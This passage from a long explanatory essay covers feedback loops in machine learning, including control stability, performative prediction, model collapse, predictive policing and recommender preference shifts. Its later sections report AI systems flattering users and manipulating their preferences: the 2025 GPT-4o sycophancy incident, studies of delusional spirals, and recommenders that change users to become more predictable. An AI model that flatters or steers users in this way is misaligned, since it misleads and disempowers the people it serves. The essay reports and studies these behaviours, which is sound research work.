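Action chunking, a common practice in robot learning, prevents this growth in some systems. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it looks at the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the system is stable by itself, long enough chunks keep the error in operation within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts. The proof assumes that the learned policy stabilises some internal model of the system, but this model need not be accurate. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants.

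Carrying out a chunk of actions without replanning can help here because the learned feedback is what destabilises the system. During a chunk that feedback is switched off, and the system's own stability shrinks the error. Predicting a long sequence but replanning after each action doesn't help, because the feedback stays on. MPC has reason to replan at every step because its feedback corrects the model's errors. In a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks drastically raised the success rate, even though the policy had access to the full state.

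The guarantee no longer holds when the system is unstable by itself. Robot arms often avoid this instability because the policy only commands a position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ whatever algorithm or policy the learner uses, provided the system has enough state variables. Avoiding this growth requires more information than the expert's ordinary demonstrations contain. For instance, a learner that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise them.

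The other option is to collect different data. Zhang and colleagues let the expert choose an action, add random noise when the machine carries it out, and record the original action. The data then contain small deviations and the expert's response to each. The noise pushes the system in the directions that the policy's own action errors would, so it doesn't have to disturb every state variable. They prove that this method can prevent compounding error when the dynamics and the expert are smooth and the expert's closed loop is stable.

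Some demonstrations should be free of noise, because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep some error no matter how many runs it gets. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert for new data. Noise is harder to use on a physical machine. With a car, for example, someone has to decide how far it may deviate from its lane to produce a useful correction.

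### Value learning is a feedback loop too

A temporal-difference learner trains partly on its own output. It moves its value estimate V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If a table stores each state's value separately, changing V(s) doesn't change V(s′). In a neural network, the two estimates share parameters, so updating V(s) can also move the target.

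A two-state example shows how this can diverge. Every episode goes from state 1 to state 2 and then ends, and all rewards are zero. The approximation has one weight w, with V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w, so the correct answer is w = 0. If the learner trains only on the move from state 1 to state 2, with step size α, each update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, an initial error of 1 grows to about 2,200, although the learner has never received a reward.

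Deep reinforcement learning can damp this loop in several ways. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, computed its targets from an older copy of its network, called the target network, which it replaced at intervals. A later algorithm, DDPG, updates the copy at every step, moving each parameter a small fraction of the way toward its value in the current network. Buşoniu and colleagues note that target networks improve convergence but slow learning, and that small steps make training longer and require more data.

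Neither a smaller step nor a target network stops the divergence in this example. A smaller step only makes w grow more slowly. With a target network, w settles at 1.8 times its old value before each replacement, so the error keeps growing. The divergence comes from which transitions the learner trains on. If it trains equally often on the final transition, where the target is zero, the factor becomes 1 − 3.2α. The error then shrinks for any α below 0.625, while larger steps overshoot, as a controller with too much gain does.

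Another remedy is to include more real rewards in the target before relying on an estimate. In the example, a two-step target reaches the end of the episode and equals zero, so each update shrinks the error to 1 − α times its previous value. Such targets are noisier when rewards or transitions are random. Buşoniu and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning lacks the theoretical guarantees available for some simpler approximations, though it can handle problems that they cannot.

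Reinforcement learning researchers often call learning "stable" when it converges, but the policy it converges to can still make the closed loop unstable, as in the discounting example. If a machine learns while it runs, the policies it uses before convergence must be stable too. Similarly, an adaptive controller's parameter updates can destabilise the loop.

### Building stability into learning

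One way to encourage stability is to train a Lyapunov function together with the policy and penalise the policy wherever the function fails to fall. In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used a learned model to check the function on a grid of test points, but such a grid becomes impractically large with many state variables. Without a model, the learner would have to try out every state.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to replace these checks with a single average over M recorded runs of T steps. Let c(s) be the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum c̄, and let L be a candidate Lyapunov function between α₁c and α₂c. The average of

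L(s(t+1)) − L(s(t)) + α₃c(s(t))

over all recorded steps has to be at most −ε, for some positive ε and α₃. If the runs are also long enough, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the mean squared distance from the target goes to zero. This bound approaches 1 as M grows.

The theorem assumes that the state's probability distribution converges to a single long-run distribution at a known minimum rate. This assumption excludes many unstable loops, because a state that diverges to infinity has no such distribution. The starting states must also cover a neighbourhood of the target.

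A more serious problem is that the theorem's two conditions on the data contradict each other. L is never negative and never exceeds α₂c̄, so over T steps it can fall by at most α₂c̄ in total. The required average is therefore possible only if ε ≤ α₂c̄/T. But the condition on the length of the runs is

T ≥ ((α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε)^(1/(1−β)),

where β, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution converges. Rearranged, this requires ε to be at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T^(1−β), which is always larger than α₂c̄/T. No set of runs can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as stated never applies. The settings of the experiment also miss the length condition by a wide margin: they would require at least 150,000 steps per run, and training used 250.

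The learning algorithm can still be useful without the guarantee. It modifies REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, by adding the value of L at the end of each run to the accumulated cost. This penalizes the policy for leaving the system in a bad final state, much as MPC can penalize a bad last planned state. Han and colleagues tested the algorithm on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the policy pushes a cart left, right or not at all to balance a pole and return the cart to the centre of its track. With their method, the system settled from several starting positions, while ordinary REINFORCE failed to hold the cart's position and left the pole oscillating. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since they compared sample trajectories with a single baseline on one simulated task.

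When random disturbances never stop, a system usually cannot converge exactly to its target. Schoellig and colleagues describe a weaker certificate, in which the average change in the Lyapunov function is at most a constant minus a penalty that grows with the deviation from the target. The long-run average of this penalty is then no larger than the constant. The certificate can therefore cover a noisy machine that stays near its target but never comes to rest there.

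Other methods restrict the learner to policies already known to be stable. In 2002 Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto let a learning agent switch between controllers designed with a Lyapunov function. According to Han and colleagues, this ensured that any policy the agent learned would be safe. In the one-number system without delay, an engineer who knows only that the coefficient lies between 0.9 and 1.5 can let the learner choose any gain between 0.5 and 1.9. Each gain in that range stabilises every system she considers possible, so the learner can optimise reward without risking stability. But a wider range of possible coefficients leaves fewer safe gains, and if that range spans 2 or more, no constant gain is safe for all of them.

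## When does retraining on data the model has influenced settle down?

People react to predictions, so even a model that takes no actions can be part of a feedback loop. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call a prediction performative if deploying the model changes the data that its owners later use to judge and retrain it. The usual response is to retrain repeatedly, each time fitting a new model to the data collected under the old one and deploying it. Over these rounds, the differences between successive models can shrink or grow.

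### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Repeated retraining chooses

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, because no other model has a lower loss on that data. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss would be on the data that other model would produce.

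An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, separates the two. Two types of customer either buy a product or don't. The model predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ for the first type and 0.5 − θ for the second. The true chances are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.25θ) and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.25θ), so the predictions partly fulfil themselves. Retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.25θ(t).

Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, approaching 0.267, and its distance from that value shrinks to a quarter in each round. At this stable point, the model predicts that 77 per cent of the first type will buy, and 77 per cent do. The optimal value is θ = 0.4, even though the model then predicts 90 per cent and only 80 per cent buy. Its expected squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the share who buy further from 50 per cent, which makes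 each customer's choice easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the two can be far apart in general. A stable loop can also harm the people in it. Miller and colleagues identify conditions under which a developer can search for the optimal model directly. Retraining from the optimal model would move away from it. In the example, one round moves θ from 0.4 to 0.3.

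### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = influence × sensitivity / curvature < 1.

Influence is the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Sensitivity is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum.

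The proof tracks how the difference between two models changes over one round of retraining. If the models start one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most the influence. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most the influence times the sensitivity. A change in slope moves the minimum by at most that change divided by the curvature, so the retrained models are at most ρ apart. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds bring any starting model about a thousand times closer to the stable one. The small-gain condition uses the same reasoning, and here the two components of the loop are the population and the training procedure.

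Retraining can fail to settle if any of the three assumptions does not hold. Without curvature, the loss can be a straight line, whose minimum always lies at one end of the allowed range. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which each new model tilts the line the other way, so the retrained model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly it influences the data. Without a limit on sensitivity, a tiny shift in the data could change the fitted model a lot.

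Decisions based on a threshold can break the assumption of limited influence. Suppose a school helps its students whenever the model predicts a graduation rate below one half, and that all of them graduate with help and none without it. A prediction of 0 then produces a rate of 1, and a prediction of 1 produces a rate of 0. Retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no prediction is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that cutoffs in medicine and education rule out the earlier theory for this reason. This claim is too strong for a large and varied population, where a small change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff. But if many people have nearly the same score, a small change can move many of them across together, and ρ can easily exceed 1.

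To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model. They used records of 18,357 loan applicants and assumed that each applicant adjusts three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, and diverged when they could change them a lot. A method that takes one gradient step per round instead of fitting a new model from scratch also converged for weak responses, even though none of the tested settings met the theoretical condition for its convergence. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, at least here. The applicants' responses were simulated, so the experiment can't show how large ρ is for a real bank.

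### Regularisation as damping

Many platforms influence their data strongly. A video site shows people what it predicts they will watch, and much of the resulting watch time reflects the placement. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens if watch time also depends a little on something the model cannot change, such as the quality of the video. He writes average watch time as αf\* + βf, where f\* is quality, f is the prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. The site retrains with squared loss plus a penalty δf² on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. The result is

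f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

This is the one-number control loop again, with a constant push αf\* and a closed-loop factor of β/(1 + δ). It converges when the factor is between −1 and 1. The table uses α = f\* = 1, β = 1.5 and an initial prediction of 0.

| Penalty δ | Factor | First four rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | none |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | 2 |
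| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.38, 0.39 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, predictions and watch time drive each other up indefinitely. With δ = 1, the distance to the limit shrinks by a quarter in each round, and with δ = 3 it shrinks by more than half. The penalty lowers ρ by adding curvature to the loss. In this loop, regularisation works as damping, though it is usually used to stop a model from fitting noise.

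The limit, αf\*/(1 + δ − β), is proportional to quality, so the ranking is right, but the size of the predictions depends on the penalty. The predictions are also wrong as forecasts. With δ = 1, the model predicts 2, while the actual watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. The site can't simply double its predictions before using them, because that would cancel the damping and restore the factor of 1.5. The method therefore suits a recommender, which has to rank videos, better than a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted risk.

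The original loss, without the penalty, does have a stable point. Hardt shows that a developer can work out β from three successive models, then calculate the stable point and go straight to it. With β = 1.5, however, the stable point is −2 times quality, so a site that used it would rank its best videos last. Any small error would then grow by half each round.

If only the order of the predictions matters, Hardt's alternative is to rescale them to a fixed overall size after every round. This works for positive feedback of any strength. Suppose placement counts nine times as much as quality and the first model's predictions are unrelated to quality, at an angle of 90 degrees to it in the space of possible predictions. After 20 rounds, the angle is at most 14 degrees. With strong negative feedback, rescaling can fail. For α = 1 and β = −2, a model that starts with the correct ranking reverses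 its ranking every round.

Partial updates are a simpler remedy when feedback is negative. With β = −1.5 and no penalty, full retraining overshoots the stable point of 0.4 by more each time. If the developer moves only 40 per cent of the way towards each newly fitted model, the loop reaches that point in one step. Partial updates don't help when β is 1.5, because updates of any size then move the model away from the stable point.

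Hardt's basic result assumes that the influence is equally strong for every video. He also works out the case in which it varies, and there the ranking can be wrong. If one video has quality 1 and β = 1.5, and another has quality 1.2 and β = 0.5, then with a penalty of δ = 1 their predictions settle at 2 and 0.8, so the worse video ranks first. Restoring the right order requires a penalty above 5.5, which makes all the predictions small.

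The derivation also assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and data that keeps including every kind of video. A recommender that stops showing low-ranked videos violates the last condition, because it no longer collects the data needed to correct a ranking that was too low. f\* must also be independent of the model. If the site's past recommendations have shaped what people count as quality, retraining will settle on the taste those recommendations produced.

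Limited data cause a further problem when a company tests a model on some users before releasing it to all. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse the worst case, in which the test users fulfil the predictions and the wider population defies them, so the model looks accurate in the trial but fails on release. They use German labour-market records to calculate how far an employment agency could trust a model that assigns people to job training. Their guarantee weakens as the agency assigns more people, so the more the agency changes the population, the less reliably it can learn about that population. The guarantee is an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller.

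### When the influence is strong

When ρ is above 1, retraining can fail, and finding the stable model with any other algorithm can also be hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, in the worst case, it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast algorithm. The difficulty rises abruptly as ρ passes 1. If the developer accepts an error of 0.001 by the paper's measure, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

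Their hard cases have a quadratic loss and a population that responds linearly, like Hardt's model, where one line of algebra gives the stable point. But they also limit the parameters, for example to values between 0 and 1. An algorithm then has to work out which parameters end up at their lower limit, which at their upper limit and which in between. With d parameters there are 3ᵈ combinations. The problem is easy with one parameter and a continuous response, because repeatedly halving the interval finds a stable value.

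More regularisation would bring ρ back below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the meaningful stable points. In Hardt's example, the penalty replaces the original stable point of −2 with a new one at 2 or 0.4. Whether that is a loss depends on what the developer wanted from the original point.

Farina and Perdomo get around the hardness by letting the developer keep several models and pick one at random for each prediction. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Any learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero yields a stable mixture if the developer stores every model it deploys and then draws from them with equal probability. This needs no limit on ρ and allows thresholds. It works because regret guarantees hold even when an opponent chooses the next data after seeing the model,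 and a population's reaction can't be worse than such an opponent's choice.

In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round is such an algorithm. Starting from 0, its predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5. Its squared error approaches 0.25, the lowest that any fixed prediction could achieve on data that are half zeros and half ones. Randomising between the predictions of 0 and 1 that ordinary retraining produces would not be stable, because always predicting 0.5 would cut the error from 1 to 0.25.

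But the graduation rate still jumps between 0 and 1 from round to round. A stable mixture removes the reason to replace the models, though it does not necessarily stabilize the population that reacts to them. This is a serious limitation if the goal is to damp a dangerous feedback loop in Recht's sense.

Each model in the mixture must also be deployed before anyone can observe the reaction to it. A large platform may gather plenty of data every day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year, as Farina and Perdomo note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). For a convex loss, their new algorithm finds a mixture within ε of stability after about d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. The algorithm repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible solutions. With ten parameters and ε = 0.001, it needs roughly 70 deployments,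 ignoring constants and smaller factors. Under their earlier guarantee, gradient descent would need on the order of a million.

The new bound is less useful for big models. With a million parameters, it is about seven million deployments, more than gradient descent needs at the same ε. Farina and Perdomo prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when ε is below 1/d. They also show that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This includes ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

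### Model collapse

Language models form a similar loop when developers train them on web text that includes the output of earlier models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on generated data causes lasting defects. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. Researchers call this model collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites studies that found model collapse in image generators and a related decline in models that write code.

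Hardt treats this as retraining with a stable signal. Let P\* be the distribution of real text, P(t) the current model's distribution, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. With unlimited data and a perfect fit,

P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P\* + λP(t),

so each round multiplies the model's error by λ. If a tenth of the text is real and new in each round, λ is 0.9 and the error halves in about seven rounds. If all of it is generated, λ is 1 and the model stays exactly as it was.

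The equation therefore doesn't produce collapse, even in the worst case, without something more, such as the sampling error in a finite training set. Suppose an expression makes up one in a thousand words. A sample of a thousand words will miss it 37 per cent of the time. A model that matches such a sample exactly will never produce the expression, and if each later model trains only on the previous one's output, the expression never returns. In control terms, a loop with a factor of 1 has no damping, so small disturbances add up. Real data add damping because they can reintroduce the expression, but a small share of real data adds only a little. A persistent error of size e in each round can build up to 10e when a tenth of the data is real, and to 100e when a hundredth is.

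In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to the warnings about collapse by pointing out that developers don't usually throw their old data away. Models don't collapse if developers keep the original real data and add generated data to it. To see why, suppose each model only estimates an average, and the sampling error of one batch of data has variance v. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up to a variance of tv after t rounds. If the developer keeps everything, the k-th batch is only 1/k of the pool and adds v/k² to the variance, so the total never exceeds 1.65v.

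The drawback of keeping all the data is that old errors stay in the pool. Hardt calculates that if a tenth of each new batch is real, the initial error falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If no new real data arrive, the first model's error never goes away, but it doesn't grow in his idealised setting.

*Context Collapse* cites a much more pessimistic-sounding result, a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1 per cent of its training data is synthetic. This is compatible with Hardt's result if the synthetic data come from a fixed, faulty source, since adding more of the same mixture can't remove the fault. In Hardt's loop, the latest model generates the text, so the text improves as the model does.

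The two sides also use different definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data, so a stable loop can still count as collapsed. *Context Collapse* reports the objection that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups, of which complete replacement of real data is the clearest example.

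Later work has mostly narrowed down the conditions for stability. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data the developer keeps, and how the training set grows. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse, which matters because people don't publish a random sample of what models write. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently high share of real data is critical. But a developer who collects unlabelled text from the web doesn't know that share, and *SynthSentry* notes that the studies of collapse it reviews offer no procedure for deciding whether such a collection is contaminated.

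## What if a feedback loop settles on a harmful outcome?

Damping can stop a feedback loop from running away, but a well-damped loop can still come to rest somewhere harmful. Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two topics in each round. Her interest in topic A is p, the chance that she would pick A over B if she had a free choice. Each round moves her interest a tenth of the way towards what she sees:

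p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1(s(t) − p(t)),

where s is 1 if the recommender shows A and 0 if it shows B. She starts at 0.55, so a recommender that always makes the best guess shows her A. Her interest rises to about 0.84 after ten rounds and then approaches 1. Its distance from 1 shrinks by a tenth each round, so the loop is stable. Another user who starts at 0.45 ends up near 0 under the same rule, although the two began with almost the same taste.

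The platform's own figures would look good throughout, even though the recommender created the preference it now measures. The recommender's guess is right 55 per cent of the time at first and 84 per cent after ten rounds, and retraining on the new data would confirm that guess.

Suppose the platform switches after ten rounds to showing A in proportion to p. Users at 0.84 then see A 84 per cent of the time, the upward and downward pulls cancel, and average interest stays at 0.84. Individual users still drift, because chance runs of one topic push them towards 0 or 1. In this model, average interest ends up at whatever fixed share the platform picks, so to bring the average back to 0.55, the platform would have to show A 55 per cent of the time, but data collected after the shift doesn't contain that number.

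### Police patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur and sends officers there. Officers then record crimes where they patrol, and those records feed the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each day one officer draws a ball, visits the area that colour represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

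If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols do not tend towards an even split. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If area A has a crime rate of 10 per cent and area B 11 per cent, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100 per cent, but very slowly. If we ignore luck in the draws, an urn that starts balanced has to grow about 1,500-fold before B's balls outnumber A's by two to one. Real forecasting software shifts patrols towards one area faster because it discards old records, which gives new ones more weight.

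Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. If reports get half the weight and reflect true crime rates, the urn formula gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to its 52.4 per cent share of crime. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports alone don't remove the error, and it grows when crime rates differ more.

Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. If patrols go to an area 90 per cent of the time, the system drops 90 per cent of the incidents discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other area. The number of records kept from each area is then proportional to its crime rate, and the urn converges to the right split.

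They tested this on data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had derived from public-health surveys. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Dividing patrols in proportion to drug use would send 61 per cent to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the uncorrected urn sent nearly all patrols there, while the corrected urn settled around 61 per cent. The filter also worked when applied to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, though the results stayed noisy.

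The correction works only if the probability of each visit is known and every area always has some chance of being visited. If officers always go to the area with the highest forecast, no data arrive from the other areas, and no filter can replace the missing data. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. They note considerable evidence against this assumption, and the correction may fail if it is false.

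### Incentives to change people

The recommender in the two-topic example changed its user without planning to. A system can also learn to change people because doing so raises its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. But a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and the score doesn't show which happened.

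One precaution is to make the learner short-sighted, so that it has no incentive to change users for the sake of later rewards. Krueger and colleagues show that this is difficult to do reliably. In one test, cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner with a discount factor of zero should therefore never cooperate. Basic policy gradient passed the test, but Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning rarely explored, so its current action usually matched its previous one, and it attributed the reward from earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

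Population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often failed too. Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment mostly fixed this, because another learner then received the benefit of each investment. The fix did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that users' interests respond to what they see, so it shows how a training method can exploit that response but doesn't measure how strongly real readers respond.

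Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and penalise the preference shifts that recommenders cause before deploying them. They trained a neural network on the past choices of simulated users to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then scored each recommender's items by the preferences users ended up with, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if shown random items. Adding the last two scores to the training objective penalises a recommender for showing items that users like only because it changed their preferences.

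| Recommender | Score by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their original preferences, the content it showed them had no value. The penalty prevented most of this, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent, which is more than the "slight expense" Carroll and colleagues describe. Engagement was only about 8 per cent lower than with the short-sighted recommender.

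These figures come from training and scoring with the simulated users' true dynamics. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the unpenalised long-term recommender on a learned model of users, its combined score was 7.17 under that model, but its true score was 3.36. The penalised recommender still scored higher under the learned model, but an error of this size would matter to a company deciding whether a shift is acceptable.

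The penalty also fails to prevent some harmful shifts. In the two-topic example, A scores at least as high as B whether the score is based on the user's current interest, her initial interest of 0.55, or the interest she would have developed if shown topics at random. With the equal weights that Carroll and colleagues used, the penalised recommender would therefore still show her A every time. Their objective discourages steering people towards things they didn't want, but it can allow a slight preference to become an exclusive one.

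### What happens on real platforms

Recht argued in 2020 that reinforcement learning already works in the real world, in the ranking systems that generate internet revenue. These systems estimate the value of each item from past data and show the one with the highest estimate, a method known as a greedy contextual bandit. He added that many researchers had linked this algorithm to misinformation, polarisation and radicalisation.

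This describes the loop accurately. A bandit algorithm considers only the immediate reward, so it doesn't plan to change anyone, but the two-topic example shows that it can still change people. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, write that social media sites relied largely on ordinary prediction models trained on viewing histories, while Google was moving towards reinforcement learning. They also cite a 2018 report that recommendations produced over 70 per cent of views on YouTube. Much of the data used to train each new model therefore reflected what earlier models had recommended.

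The link to polarisation is less certain. Gilbert and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation into the effects of YouTube's recommendations in Brazil, but they ask whether political instability comes from a platform's choice of metric or from the mere presence of conspiracy videos. Reporting on what people watched can't distinguish between these causes.

Two experiments during the 2020 US election tested whether changing people's social media feeds would change their political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied another 23,000 Facebook users and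 showed some of them about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they reranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days in 2024. Reducing or increasing the number of hostile partisan posts changed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

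The Facebook and Instagram results count against the idea that ranking quickly polarises the average user. They are weaker evidence about the whole feedback loop, because the experiments changed individual feeds while publishers kept writing for the usual ranking. The experiments also lasted three months, which can't undo years of earlier exposure. Recht was right that these systems are learning loops that include people, but the experiments don't support the claim that the algorithm itself drives polarisation.

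### Assistants that learn to please

Training chat assistants on users' ratings creates a similar loop. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

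OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive ratings. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

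People stopped this loop within days because the change was large enough to notice. A series of smaller changes would be harder to catch, since each version might seem only slightly more agreeable than the last. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could help if people come to regret being flattered. But in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender with the longer horizon had more to gain from changing what satisfied people. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy a problem for the whole industry.

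Later research has measured parts of this loop. In experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the model's responses mentioned the other person and their perspective less often.

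*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. Those flagged as potentially disempowering the user, for instance by distorting their judgement, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users rated whole conversations and had no alternative answers to compare, so the data can't show that the disempowering parts led to the higher ratings. Training on these ratings could still reward such conversations.

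In extreme cases, a user and an assistant reinforce a false belief over a long exchange, which researchers call a delusional spiral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. These logs don't show how often such spirals occur.

This can happen even to a rational user. Suppose ten true facts support a belief and ten equally strong ones count against it, each changing the odds by a factor of two. If an assistant mentions only the supporting facts, a user who takes them for a fair sample goes from even odds to 1,024 to 1 without hearing a false statement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral. Warning users about sycophancy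 made spirals less common in the model, but neither that nor reducing the chatbot's factual errors eliminated them. In another mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), the user's opinion has two stable states, one of them delusional, and a small difference at the start can decide which one the user reaches, as in the two-topic example. These two papers show how a spiral could work, but they don't measure how real users respond.

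### What a remedy has to measure

These loops take different forms, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a policy reacts to its latest observation, as when a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room. In behavioural feedback, the policy itself changes as it learns from the results, as when a smart thermostat adjusts its settings after a cold month. In exogenous feedback, the surrounding world changes in response to the system, as when the household starts to dress differently because of the new settings.

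| Feedback | Video recommender | Police patrols | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | picks the next video from the viewing history | sends officers where the forecast is high | answers the conversation so far |
| Behavioural | retrains on watch time | retrains on recorded crimes | trains on users' ratings |
| Exogenous | creators make more sensational videos | residents report crime less readily | people begin to ask for personal advice |

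Measuring control feedback requires tracking the same person over time. For behavioural feedback, the developer must know how earlier versions of the system shaped the training data. The police correction accounts for this influence by using the probability of each visit. Exogenous feedback is the hardest to measure because it can occur outside the platform's data, and a trial on a few users won't show how creators respond once everyone has the new version.

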